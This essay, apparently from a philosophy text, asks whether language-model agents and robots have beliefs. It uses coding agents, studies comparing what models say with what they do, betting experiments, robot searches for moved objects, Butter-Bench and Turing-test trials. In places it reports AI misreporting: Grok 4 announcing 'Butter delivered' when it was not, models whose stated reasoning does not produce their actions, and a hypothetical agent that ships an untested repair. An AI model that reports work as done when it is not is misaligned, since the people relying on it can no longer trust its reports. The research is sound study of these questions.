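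### Text as a field of action

Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that a model needs tools to reveal beliefs and desires. They respond to the objection that producing text is too limited an activity by arguing that some models now control robot arms, and that text already offers a rich enough range of actions, since people do so much of their own business in writing. They see no reason why a human being who only ever acted through text could not have beliefs and desires.

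Like Izzy in his sensory deprivation chamber, this person is easy to credit with beliefs partly because they are human. Both examples show that a person confined to text still has beliefs, but they don't show that acting through text would be enough to give beliefs to something that had none.

Goldstein and Levinstein's first piece of evidence comes from games. Mei and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT play the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide some money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change in this way, but it asked for a smaller share as responder if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. That seems doubtful, because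 the textbook solution is for the proposer to offer as little as possible, whichever role it has played before. The changes look more like sympathy, or like earlier text affecting later text.

Coding agents are better evidence. They divide a large task into parts, write and correct code in several files, run tests, and try another approach when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe such an agent as having beliefs about the state of the code, a desire to meet the user's specification, and an intention to follow its current plan, which it often writes out as a list.

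### Repairing a library's fines

In an invented example, a library charges members 20p for each day a book is late, but its program also fines people who return books on the due date. A librarian asks an agent to fix this.

The agent opens the file that calculates fines and finds that the program charges a member who returns a book at or after the due time. It changes the condition to "after" and writes that the test for books returned on the due date should now pass. It runs the test, which fails because the program still charges 20p. The agent writes that this is unexpected and opens the file that records loans. It finds that the program stores each due date as midnight at the start of that day, so a book returned at three in the afternoon counts as fifteen hours late. The agent changes the program to compare only calendar dates, and the test passes.

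| What the agent does | What an interpreter would ascribe | A simpler description |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the fines file | A desire to stop the wrong fines, and a belief that their cause is in this file | Requests about fines usually lead to files with "fines" in the name |
| Edits the comparison and predicts a pass | A belief that the comparison was the only fault | Programmers often write something hopeful after an edit |
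| Writes that the failure is unexpected | Surprise at finding that this belief was false | Remarks like this often follow failure messages |
| Opens the loans file | A belief that the stored dates may be wrong | Trouble with dates often leads programmers to where the dates come from |
| Compares calendar dates and runs the test again | A belief that due dates mean midnight, and a new plan based on it | This is a common repair for a common mistake |

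Every entry in the right-hand column is plausible. Together, the entries describe a model that continues a familiar kind of record, a programmer's work log. But this description needs a new regularity at every step, whereas the interpreter explains all five steps with one desire and a few beliefs that carry over between steps.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against an even simpler description, that a model only predicts words, when it is inferred from what developers first trained the model to do. Anyone who makes this inference, which they call the redescription fallacy, mistakes the training goal for a complete account of what the trained system does and ignores later training for other purposes. Describing the agent as only predicting text therefore doesn't rule out that it believes the dates are wrong, just as describing Joe as only moving his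 legs doesn't rule out that he is walking to the fridge.

Behaviourists take seriously the objection that models do well on cases resembling their training examples and fail on others. An examiner can test this by giving the agent a faulty lending-library program that has meaningless file names and stores each due date as the number of hours left until the end of the year. Familiarity explains less of the agent's success if it still finds the fault, and more if it starts correcting a midnight problem that this program doesn't have.

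The agent's surprise needs its own test, because an agent can easily write "unexpected" without being surprised. Programmers sometimes run a software test that they expect to fail, to confirm that it detects a fault before they repair it. The examiner could show the same failure message to two copies of the agent, one that has predicted a pass and one that has predicted a failure. If only the first stops to investigate, its reaction depends on what it predicted. If both write that the result is unexpected, they are just responding to the word "failed".

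The new belief about midnight should also affect the agent's later work. If the librarian next asks for reminder emails on the morning before a book is due, the agent should account for how the program stores dates, even though the librarian did not mention it.

### Saying one thing and choosing another

In the library example, the agent's remarks fit its actions. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether this holds in general. They compiled 1,225 pairs of questions, each pair with matching answers. The "word" question in one pair is whether adults should teach children to compete or to co-operate. In the "deed" question, the model is a summer-camp counsellor who can organise either an individual obstacle race or a team challenge. Other pairs concern personal values, moral principles and textbook economics. GPT-4 wrote the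 situations, and two graduate students checked them and rewrote about 15 per cent.

A model that picked answers at random would be consistent on half of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the twelve models, was consistent on 76 per cent, Llama 3 70B Instruct on 73 per cent and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 66 per cent. Llama 2 7B Chat did no better than chance, at 49 per cent. Asking GPT-4 to explain its guiding belief before it answered raised its score only to 79 per cent. The researchers also trained some models to reverse either their stated views or their chosen actions. Whichever they left untrained often did not change to match, and many of those answers moved the wrong way.

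These results seem to count against crediting those models with steady beliefs, but the "deeds" were only answers to multiple-choice questions. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of agents that operate tools, makes the same point about the test. Some of the pairs are also loosely matched. A person can think that all children should finish school and still direct one struggling pupil towards job training. Another pair asks whether the model wants to make its parents proud. It has no parents, so it has to answer as an imagined character, and nothing ensures that it imagines the same one both times.

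The textbook questions avoid these problems because they have correct answers. For example, a word question tests the rule that GDP counts only final goods. The matching deed question asks how much to include in GDP when a car is sold for $20,000 and the manufacturer bought its tyres and CD player for $900. A model that gets the word question right but answers $20,900 to the deed question has not applied the rule. GPT-4 Turbo was consistent on 79 per cent of the textbook pairs, and most of the other models on less than 60 per cent.

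*Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests for models, describes a comparison that used 180 statements about personality and 180 practical situations. Twelve models matched their self-descriptions significantly less well than people did.

### Pressing the wrong button

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave models a game in which their choices affected what happened next. The model was in a room with coloured buttons, each of which gave a varying reward, and had to collect as much reward as possible in 50 presses. To do well, a player must try enough buttons to find out which are good and then mostly press the best.

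A standard rule gives each button a score and tells the player to press the one with the highest. In its usual form, the score is

average payout so far + c√(ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of presses so far, *n* is how many of them were of this button, and *c* sets how much weight exploration gets. The second term is large for buttons that the player has seldom pressed. The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them.

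Schmied and colleagues report what they call a gap between knowing and doing in a language model. The model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its written workings. When its workings were correct, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64 per cent).

The model's calculation is some evidence that it believes a certain button is the best choice, and its action is evidence that it doesn't. But as with Ann's umbrella, one act fits several pairs of belief and desire. A player who preferred a fairly safe payout now to a better chance later would press the familiar button even if they accepted the calculation. The instructions told the model to maximise its total, but the experiment also has to test whether it had that goal. The calculation might also have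 had little influence on the last line of the model's output, in which case the model had no settled belief to act on.

When the researchers made the model try every button first, it played almost as well as the standard rule. So it could use evidence once it had some, and its main weakness was exploring. The researchers also trained the two smaller versions of Gemma 2 on the rewards they earned. After this training, the smallest version tried more buttons, and both versions got better results.

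Some apparent gaps between what a model says and what it does come from how researchers read its output. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with their actions. When a program searched the agents' ordinary prose for a decision, it found mismatches in 26.4 per cent of cases for a Haiku model and 22.0 per cent for a Flash-Lite model. When the agents had to label their decisions explicitly, the figures fell to 0.7 and 1.8 per cent. The agents had nearly always done what they said, and the program had misread them. Gemma had a different problem, in that its reasoning pointed to one button but its stated decision named another.

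### Stated probabilities and bets

Researchers in 2026 have mostly compared the probabilities a model states with the choices it makes. This allows for partial confidence, which a yes-or-no question hides. If a model gives a horse a 60 per cent chance of winning, it should accept a bet that wins £2 or loses £1, which is worth taking whenever the chance is above a third. Refusing would suggest that the model is less confident than it stated or that it dislikes betting.

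Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way to test stated probabilities without assuming what the model wants. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked in one conversation how likely a disease was. In a separate conversation they asked what to do. If the stated probability *p* is the model's real degree of belief, two things should follow:

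1. Once *p* is fixed, the choice *a* should give no more information about whether the patient is ill, θ. In symbols, *a* ⊥ θ | *p*.
2. As *p* rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are more worthwhile if the patient is ill.

A model would break the first condition if, for example, among patients to whom it gives a 30 per cent chance of disease, it ordered more tests for those who turn out to be ill than for those who don't. Its choices would then reflect something that its stated figure left out. The second condition is necessary because a model that stated random numbers and chose at random would meet the first. Yamin and colleagues prove that any agent that pursues its goals roughly rationally, even with some randomness, satisfies both conditions if it states its true beliefs.

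This partly answers Chisholm and Geach's objection that behaviour reveals beliefs only to someone who already knows the agent's desires. The researchers still have to assume that what the model wants can depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Otherwise an interpreter could explain every choice by saying that the model wanted to take that action for that patient, without attributing any beliefs about illness to it. Like Schwitzgebel's limit on excuses, this restriction stops an interpreter from explaining everything away.

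Across the four medical settings combined, the models' choices contained some information that their stated probabilities lacked, but the difference was small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, extends the comparison to three subjects: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment will turn out. Each subject had 500 cases, and for each case the researchers gave the model 16 differently worded requests. In some they asked for a probability, and in others they asked for a decision or offered a bet.

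Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision, they used the formula

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*),

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds, *z*/(1 − *z*). The constants α and β belong to the particular request, so a model can be cautious about bets and bold about medical tests. But its tendency to say yes must rise or fall steadily with *z*, which prevents the formula from fitting just any behaviour.

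The researchers estimated *z* from a model's stated probabilities and used it to predict the model's decisions, then estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the stated probabilities. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in responses. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, which suggests that one degree of belief per case was enough. For the best models, predictions also remained accurate for a kind of request or a subject that the researchers had not used to fit the formula.

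Another way to find a model's degree of belief is to keep raising the probability needed to make acting worthwhile and see where the model stops acting. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this switching point with the probability that the model states. The two were closer for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than for Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6. A model that switched back and forth would have no single switching point, but in at least 95 per cent of the reported trials Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash switched only once.

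Stronger models seem to have a narrower gap between their statements and their choices. The evidence comes mainly from comparing models within the same study, since scores on the camp-counsellor questions are little help in predicting how a newer model would do on bets. Developers may also come to aim for agreement directly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) presents the same choice as a bet, an insurance policy and a contract. If the break-even probability is 25 per cent, a model could pay 100 for insurance that pays out 400, or stake 100 to win 300, and a model that accepts one should accept the other. For a behaviourist, coherence that comes from training is as good as any other, provided that it extends beyond the kinds of choice used in the training.

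A more serious limitation is that these models mostly wrote down how they would bet or treat patients, without doing either, so the experiments show that different linguistic dispositions are consistent with one another. To test how a model acts through software, researchers could ask copies of the library agent how likely its repair is to work, and then watch whether the original runs the full set of tests or sends the program straight to the librarian. An agent that gives its repair a 50 per cent chance of working and sends the program untested shows a real conflict between what it says and what it does, unless it doesn't care whether the repair works.

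### Borrowed goals, lost memories and shallow training

Goldstein and Levinstein mention three features of agents that make it harder to credit them with beliefs and desires. First, an agent gets its goals from the user's instructions. The library agent would have been just as ready to add a new fine as to remove one, so the desire to stop the wrong fines seems to be the librarian's.

Employees also take on goals that other people set, and nobody doubts that employees have beliefs. But an employee has further reasons to do the work, such as wanting the wages, and an agent may have nothing comparable. Stalnaker's definitions require only that an agent be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy a desire, wherever the desire comes from. The agent has that disposition while it is working, and it also forms smaller goals that the librarian never mentioned, such as finding out how the program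 stores dates. It also matters whether any goals persist from one user's task to the next. If an agent avoids destroying data whatever it is working on, it has a goal that no particular user gave it, although its developers may have.

The second complication is that an agent without saved notes starts each session from nothing, so it doesn't build up beliefs as a person does. As of 2026, some agents can save notes at the end of a session and read them at the beginning of the next. The library agent might record that due dates mean midnight, and use this a month later when someone asks for reminder emails.

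The question of whether such a note amounts to a belief resembles one that Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised in 1998. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes a museum's address in a notebook. They argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Their argument depends on Otto always carrying the notebook, routinely consulting it and trusting its contents. An agent's notes may or may not meet these conditions. If the agent opens the file only when a user reminds it, or ignores its contents, the note is more like a reference book than a memory. Even good notes preserve only what the agent chose to write down, and anyone with access to the file can change them.

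Memory does not resolve the third complication, which comes from Millière. He argues that the usual methods of training models to behave well produce shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of the prompt, rather than a real ability to weigh considerations against one another. An agent's behaviour comes from its original training, later adjustments, the developer's instructions and the user's request, with no clear ranking among them, so its apparent desires may not form a coherent set.

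Xu and colleagues found that training on words didn't carry over to deeds, which fits this description, though their models were small and are now old. The newer results on bets are a weaker answer to Millière than they might seem, because they concern how sure a model is, and he is mainly concerned with what it aims at. A patchwork of aims would still make beliefs harder to identify. Yamin and colleagues could leave a model's desires unknown only because they assumed that those desires stayed fixed from one patient to the next. If rewording a request changes what an agent is trying to achieve, an interpreter can explain a surprising action by a change of belief or aim, and may be unable to tell which.

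## A robot that must find the pills

A behaviourist who thinks that believers need bodies won't be satisfied by a software agent, which can delete a file but can't open a fridge, but might be satisfied by a robot. Schwitzgebel thinks that once robots share rooms with people, talking about what the robots believe will be practically unavoidable. His main example is a nursing robot that looks after a patient's pills.

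The robot left the pills in a drawer yesterday, and someone has secretly moved them. At pill time, it heads for the drawer. Schwitzgebel adapts this from a test that psychologists give to children. In a common version, a child sees a doll put a marble in a basket and leave, and then sees someone move the marble to a box. The child has to say where the doll will look when it comes back. The robot is in the doll's position, so the trial shows whether the robot itself acts on a false belief, not whether it understands that others can have false beliefs.

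The robot goes to the drawer, so it is natural to say that it thinks the pills are still there. Schwitzgebel expects a believer to do more than go there. If asked beforehand, it would say that the pills are in the drawer. If it found the drawer empty, it would say something like "The pills are supposed to be here; did somebody move them?" It would then search or call for help, or at least not offer the patient an empty hand. He thinks a robot that behaved this way, and was sophisticated enough in other ways, such as in its use of language, would meet reasonable behavioural criteria for belief*.

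People may say that a robot "thinks" something without holding that it really has beliefs, a claim Datteri (2025) notes in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, found that substantial proportions of their participants thought robots really have such states or were undecided, and that reflection changed few minds. Schwitzgebel's prediction that everyone will gradually drop the asterisk may therefore take some time to come true.

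### What a list of places can do

Simple programs can produce much of this behaviour. Suppose the robot contains a list with one line for each object, and the line for the pills reads "bedroom, second drawer on the left". One program steers the robot to the place on the list, and another reads the line aloud when somebody asks. If someone moves the pills without changing the line, the robot will go to the wrong drawer and tell visitors the wrong place. With one more rule, which plays a recorded question and rings for a nurse whenever the gripper closes on nothing, the robot would do nearly everything Schwitzgebel describes.

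Other trials would separate this robot from one with a wider pattern of dispositions:

| Trial | Robot with only the list | Robot that behaves like a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Porters carry the whole chest of drawers into the next room while the robot watches | Goes to where the chest used to stand | Goes to the next room |
| A nurse mentions that she emptied the drawers to clean them | Goes to the drawer | Asks where the pills are now |
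| A visitor asks whether a toddler can safely play in the bedroom | Has no suitable answer | Mentions the pills in the drawer |
| A doctor asks it to make sure the patient takes no more of the pills | Has no rule for this | Removes the pills, or asks someone to |
| The drawer was empty yesterday, and the robot found the pills on a shelf | Goes to the drawer again | Goes to the shelf |

The toddler and the doctor matter because they give the robot a goal other than fetching the pills. On Stalnaker's definitions, a belief about the pills should combine with whatever goal the robot has. A programmer who knew these trials in advance could write a rule for each, so an examiner would have to keep inventing new trials. A behaviourist would object to a list of rules only if the robot stopped behaving appropriately in situations the rules didn't cover.

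Fetching things is a weak test of belief by itself. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) compares ways of remembering objects in simulated homes. A memory that kept an object's history and written notes did only 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points better than a plain record of where the robot last saw the object. Neither difference was statistically clear, and neither went the same way in every household. A robot could therefore find most of what people ask for with little more than a list of where it last saw things.

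### How words become movements

In many current designs, one model talks and plans while another moves the body. Google's PaLM-E (2023), a forerunner, took in text and camera images and wrote out steps for other programs to perform. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind, describes a more developed system in which a planning model sends instructions in ordinary sentences to a vision-language-action model. This second model uses the instructions and images to produce commands for the robot's movements. The planner uses it as a tool, much as a software agent uses a browser.

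If someone asks the system to pack a suitcase for London, the planner can check the traveller's itinerary and the weather forecast, decide on a rain jacket, and tell the motor model to pack it. The motor model divides this instruction into actions that last a few seconds each, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe. Before it moves, it may also write itself smaller instructions, such as moving the gripper to the left. The report found that writing these instructions improved the model's performance on tasks with many steps.

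With the pills, a system of this kind might work as follows:

1. At pill time, the planner consults its notes, which place the pills in the second drawer.
2. It writes "open the second drawer on the left" and sends this to the motor model.
3. The motor model combines the sentence with the current camera images and produces commands for the wheels, arm and fingers.
4. The planner examines new images to judge whether the drawer is open and the pills are there. It then sends another instruction or speaks to the nurse.

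The planner stores the record of where the pills are and can talk about them. The motor model can open drawers and responds to what the camera shows.

Skills can also transfer between robots. The Gemini motor model controls two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid, and each could perform some tasks that appeared only in another robot's training examples. This is a little like letting someone use a skill they already have, because nobody had to teach the skill again for the new body. But the training included all three robots, so the model had already learned to move each of them in other ways.

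*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor on 30 July 2026 with the same division of labour. The new planner talks to people and manages tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The motor model now controls a whole humanoid, which can walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. Google DeepMind also introduced a test of whether the planner can predict that a task is impossible and ask for human help when it is unsure. A nursing robot would need that ability when it found the drawer empty, but the announcement gives no scores on the test.

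Another way to join language to movement is for a single model to alternate between writing its next step and producing movements. A language model can also write a program that controls an arm, as *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes. In one demonstration in *CaP-X* (2026), a model used this method to look for a lime under one of three upturned cups, which the arm had to check in turn.

### Looking for things that people have moved

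Researchers have built robots whose searches resemble the one in Schwitzgebel's story. The robot in *OASIS* (2026) returns to the position from which it photographed an object and takes a new picture from the same angle, which a model compares with the old one. If the object has gone, the robot checks whether it happened to photograph the object elsewhere on the way. If not, the robot works out where such an object is likely to be. The robot in *CMAR-search* (2026) similarly tries the original container and its surroundings first. A language model then suggests other places based on what it has learned about human habits.

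*Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reports a physical trial. A robot mapped a scene under human control, and then an experimenter swapped the positions of half the objects. The robot had to notice what was missing, find it and put it back. It located 18 of the 20 moved objects, but only half of its attempts to grasp an object succeeded. A failed grasp is weak evidence of what the robot believes, since a person with stiff fingers can fail to pick up pills while knowing exactly where they are.

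Recognising that something is absent can be harder than finding it. Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026), in *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, examined systems that compare a description with a robot's stored pictures or captions. When the object was absent, these systems correctly reported this at most 9 per cent of the time. Such a search looks for the closest match, and there is always one, even if it is the wrong object. Adding a second step that inspected the candidate pictures made the reports about as reliable as those from an exhaustive search. Without this step, a nursing robot sent for missing pills might bring the patient something else, such as toothpaste.

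The opposite mistake is to announce too soon that something has gone. *CHASE* (2026) describes a robot that searches under magazines and inside containers. When the robot fails to see inside a container, it treats the result as inconclusive. Its success rate on questions about what a container held was 55 to 85 per cent, compared with 35 to 60 per cent for a rival method. The robot in *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026) also avoids giving too much weight to a partial view. It learned over ten tours where each object usually was, and then found objects in 14 of 15 searches, compared with 10 and 11 for two simpler kinds of memory.

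The best evidence here about belief is what the robot does after it discovers its mistake. *HSGNav* (2026) compares two versions of a system that searches for objects as people repeatedly move them. Both versions check what they find, but only one removes a record from its searches when a check disproves it. They did equally well in the first round, but by the third the version that removed disproved records succeeded 78.4 per cent of the time and the other 60.8 per cent. When the robots had to look again for an object that had not moved since, the figures were 76.5 and 52.9 per cent. A robot that reports that a drawer is empty but keeps going back to it has not fully changed its belief*.

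If the robot deleted the old record altogether, it could no longer tell the nurse where the pills had been. *OVMAN* (2026) proposes a benchmark that includes this sort of knowledge, with requests that send a robot to a place where an object used to be. People usually remember both that the pills were in the drawer and that they no longer are.

A language model needs more than common sense about where things belong to search well. *Knowing Where to Look* (2026) compares a language-model planner with a method that combines likely locations with the layout of the space. The planner found the object in 7 of 16 trials, and the combined method found it in 14. Sixteen trials are few, but the combined method succeeded in every trial where the planner succeeded. The planner may have been right about where people keep pens but chosen poorly where to look next.

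### Passing the butter

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested only the planning half of such robots. They connected language models to a wheeled robot with a camera and a tray but no arms, so a model only had to choose simple commands, such as to drive to a point, take a photograph or send a message. The robot had to bring someone butter in an office. Each model attempted six tasks five times each. For comparison, three people operated the same robot through a web page.

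| | Average over six tasks | Notices that the person has moved | Waits until the person has taken the butter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 67% |

The task of noticing an absence resembles the pill case. The office map marked where the person sat, but the person had gone elsewhere. The model had to recognise this from the camera and then ask or keep looking, and no model did so in any of its five attempts. Special training for robots didn't help, since Gemini ER 1.5 had received it and scored below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, and five attempts per model in one office is a small sample, but failure in all thirty attempts is hard to attribute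 to chance.

On one run, Grok 4 announced "Butter delivered at your location!" and set off for its charger within six seconds. The robot couldn't lift the butter off its own tray, and nobody had confirmed taking it. Its words and movement were consistent with each other, since a robot that believed it had finished would say so and leave, but neither was consistent with what had happened to the butter.

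A better example of conflict came when a model tried to warn people about some stairs. It drove the robot closer to photograph them and steered so badly that the robot went over the edge. Its messages suggested that it believed the stairs were dangerous, and the fall is weak evidence against that belief because it resulted from poor steering.

A later benchmark, *RoboQuest* (2026), also finds that models sometimes decide before they have looked. In 27 to 29 per cent of all failures, the object was in a drawer or box, or under a cover, that the robot never opened. When models tried to open a compartment containing something they needed, they succeeded 75 to 90 per cent of the time, so they could often have reached the object if they had kept looking. If a robot opens one drawer of three and then says "the pills aren't in this room", its search doesn't support that claim.

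### Soup and cream cheese

A robot can also describe the right action and perform the wrong one. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) studied a single model that alternates between writing a plan and moving a robot arm. In the paper's example, the model has to put soup and butter in a basket. It correctly writes that it must pick up the soup, but then grasps the cream cheese. On familiar tasks its written plans were right every time, and most failures came from the movements.

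The researchers had the model propose several sequences of movements, simulated each one, and had another model choose the sequence whose result best matched the written plan. This raised success by 8 per cent on familiar tasks and by up to 20 per cent in unfamiliar conditions. So the model could often produce a suitable movement but didn't reliably choose it.

It is unclear whether the model mistook the cream cheese for soup. An examiner could ask what the arm is holding. If the model answers "cream cheese" and puts it back, the grasp was a slip. If it answers "soup", it may have misidentified the object, or it may just be repeating its plan. Swapping the two packets would help to distinguish these cases. If the arm still reaches for the cream cheese, it is responding to the packet, but if it reaches for the same spot, it has learned a movement regardless of which packet is there.

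Words and movements can also match without the words having any influence. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues examined this in models that drive cars in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026). They used 200 driving scenes to compare a model before and after training that rewarded it for staying close to an expert's path. The model's driving often improved even where its written explanation stayed the same or got worse, so the driving seemed to depend only loosely on the explanation.

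They divide an explanation into a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a chosen manoeuvre (z₃). Let *o* stand for what the cameras show and *a* for the path that the car takes, and let R(u, v) be 1 if v fits u and 0 if it doesn't. The explanation passes their consistency test only if this product is 1:

F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a).

A single mismatch makes the product zero, so a car that turns right after writing "turn right" can still fail, for example because it described a lorry that wasn't there. Foutter and colleagues show that a model whose explanations produced its actions would always pass if the judgements of fit were perfect. But a model could also pass by choosing its path in some other way and writing an explanation that fits it.

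One can look for the difference by changing the situation. Suppose the model's explanation for changing lanes is that a fallen tree blocks the road. If that is the real reason, the model should drive straight on when someone edits the tree out of the camera image. A behaviourist can accept this test because it concerns only what the model would do in other circumstances. Another test is to replace "keep to the lane" with "turn right" in the model's explanation and see whether the car turns. This test changes something inside the system, and a strict behaviourist would have to explain why the result mattered if the car behaved the same in every real situation.

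In practice, a loose connection between a model's words and its driving probably affects its behaviour somewhere. Foutter and colleagues trained a model to give consistent explanations, and it responded 1.6 times as well to altered, unusual scenes as a leading model did. Words that merely accompany the driving may match it on ordinary roads but stop matching it when something unusual happens, such as a tree falling.

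### When the robot says "bathroom" and goes to the bedroom

Suppose a nurse tells the robot she has moved the pills to the bathroom. The planner records the conversation, but the program that steers the robot still uses the old list. When the patient's daughter asks, the robot says the pills are in the bathroom, but at pill time it goes to the bedroom drawer.

One answer is that the robot believes what it acts on and merely says the rest. That would be hasty, since the robot can also use what the nurse said. For example, it may warn the daughter to keep the bathroom locked because the pills are there. Another answer is that the robot contains two believers. This credits the steering program with too much, because the program can't draw a conclusion from its list or apply the list to a new goal. The answer could also explain away almost any disagreement, as could treating each conversation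 as a separate agent.

Schwitzgebel's category of in-between belief fits the robot as a whole. As with Juliet, which description is useful depends on who is asking. The daughter can rely on what the robot tells her, but the patient shouldn't rely on it to bring the pills. Juliet can try to correct her reactions, but the robot's two records may be unconnected, in which case what it says about the bathroom will never change where it goes.

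It therefore matters how the robot responds when someone points out the conflict. People giving directions sometimes say "left" while pointing right. If a listener asks which they mean, they correct the mistake, and nobody concludes that they didn't know the way. We should be similarly lenient with a robot that stopped when the nurse said "But you told me they were in the bathroom", went to the bathroom, and went there again the next day. If it politely agreed with her and carried on to the drawer, the conflict between its words and its actions would be much harder to excuse.

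### Should speech and movement have to agree?

Agreement between what the robot says and does has practical value, since a nurse who can't trust what it says about the pills has to check the drawer herself. It also gives an interpreter more evidence than speech or action alone. A robot that goes to the drawer may want the pills or the bandages beside them, and if it says "I'm getting the pills", that helps the interpreter tell which. The fact that it goes to the drawer also gives some reason to think the sentence was more than a likely reply.

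However, agreement between speech and action is easy to produce. In the robot with only a list, speech and destination always match because both come from the same line. Grok 4's message also matched its departure. A method like Wu and colleagues' could also make a robot carry out a mistaken plan more faithfully. Foutter and colleagues, who are concerned with whether the stated reasons produce the action, call agreement between reasoning and action necessary but insufficient for their purposes.

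Agreement between words and actions isn't strictly necessary for belief either. A nurse might tell the robot not to let a confused patient know where the pills are. If the robot refuses to tell the patient, or misleads him, and then goes straight to the right drawer, the nurse's instruction excuses the mismatch, as the gunman does in Joe's case. The paralysed woman who spells with her eyes would also fail a test of agreement, because she can make hardly any other movements for her words to agree with.

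A better test is whether what the robot is told affects its movements, and whether what it sees affects what it says. The nurse can tell the robot that the pills are in the bathroom and see where it goes. She can also let it watch her move them, say nothing, and ask it later where they are. If separate routines controlled its speech and its movements, they would disagree in these trials even if they happened to agree yesterday. A robot that passed both trials, and also followed the chest of drawers into the next room, would have a single pattern of dispositions that showed in its speech and its movements.

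The Butter-Bench models failed a test similar to the second trial. The camera could record that the person was absent, but the models didn't change what they asked or where they looked. The robots that search for moved objects are better at using what the camera shows to guide their movement, but most experiments on them don't test what they could report about it.

### A robot that moves well but cannot speak

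A robot that cannot speak is in much the same position as Malcolm's dog. On Marcus's account, it could have beliefs if it acted as though something were the case. It could go to the drawer, find it empty, try the places where staff usually leave things, and go straight to the right shelf the next day. It could also pass the trials with the chest of drawers and the doctor's request, if it understood the request. Anyone who denied that it had beliefs about where the pills were would have to explain why those beliefs in particular require speech.

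A robot with a broken loudspeaker still has language but can't voice it, like the locked piano, whereas a robot without language lacks the ability itself, like the piano without strings. An intermediate robot follows instructions but never answers, as a motor model can without its planner. A nurse could tell this robot that the pills are in the bathroom and learn from its movements whether it had registered this.

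A robot that can't speak is limited in what it could believe, or at least in what anyone could find out about its beliefs. Its trips to a cupboard wouldn't show whether it believed that the doctor prescribed the pills or that the pharmacist recommended them. It couldn't take an ordinary Turing test, and it would fail the Total Turing Test, which requires human-like speech and bodily skill. These failures would count heavily against its having beliefs about prescriptions, but hardly at all against its believing that the pills are on the shelf.

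## The Turing tests that language models have taken

A text-only model can't perform physical actions, but it can take the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. Researchers have given versions of that test to several language models. In some trials, people picked the model as the human more often than they picked the real human. In another, 36 of 37 interrogators spotted the machine. The researchers ran the tests differently and disagreed about what counts as a pass.

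### What Turing proposed

Turing started from a party game for three. A man and a woman sit out of an interrogator's sight and answer written questions under the labels X and Y. The man tries to make the interrogator take him for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator identify them correctly. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's part as when a man played it.

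*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) follows the philosopher Jack Copeland in treating this comparison as Turing's pass mark. If interrogators wrongly pick the man in 40 out of 100 games, a machine passes if they are wrong in at least 40 out of 100 games against it. The comparison partly allows for careless interrogators, who will make mistakes in both games.

Turing's paper is unclear about whom the machine should imitate. At first the machine replaces a man who is pretending to be a woman, but *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) quotes a later passage in which the other player is also a man. In most modern versions, the machine claims to be human, and the human player only has to come across as human.

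The figures usually associated with the test, five minutes and 70 per cent, come from a prediction in the same paper. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. Interrogators could therefore still identify such a machine seven times in ten. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that this was a forecast for around the year 2000 and not part of the criterion. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing described another version, in which a jury questions a single hidden player. He said the jurors should not be experts on machines, and that it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass.

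### What later organisers counted as passing

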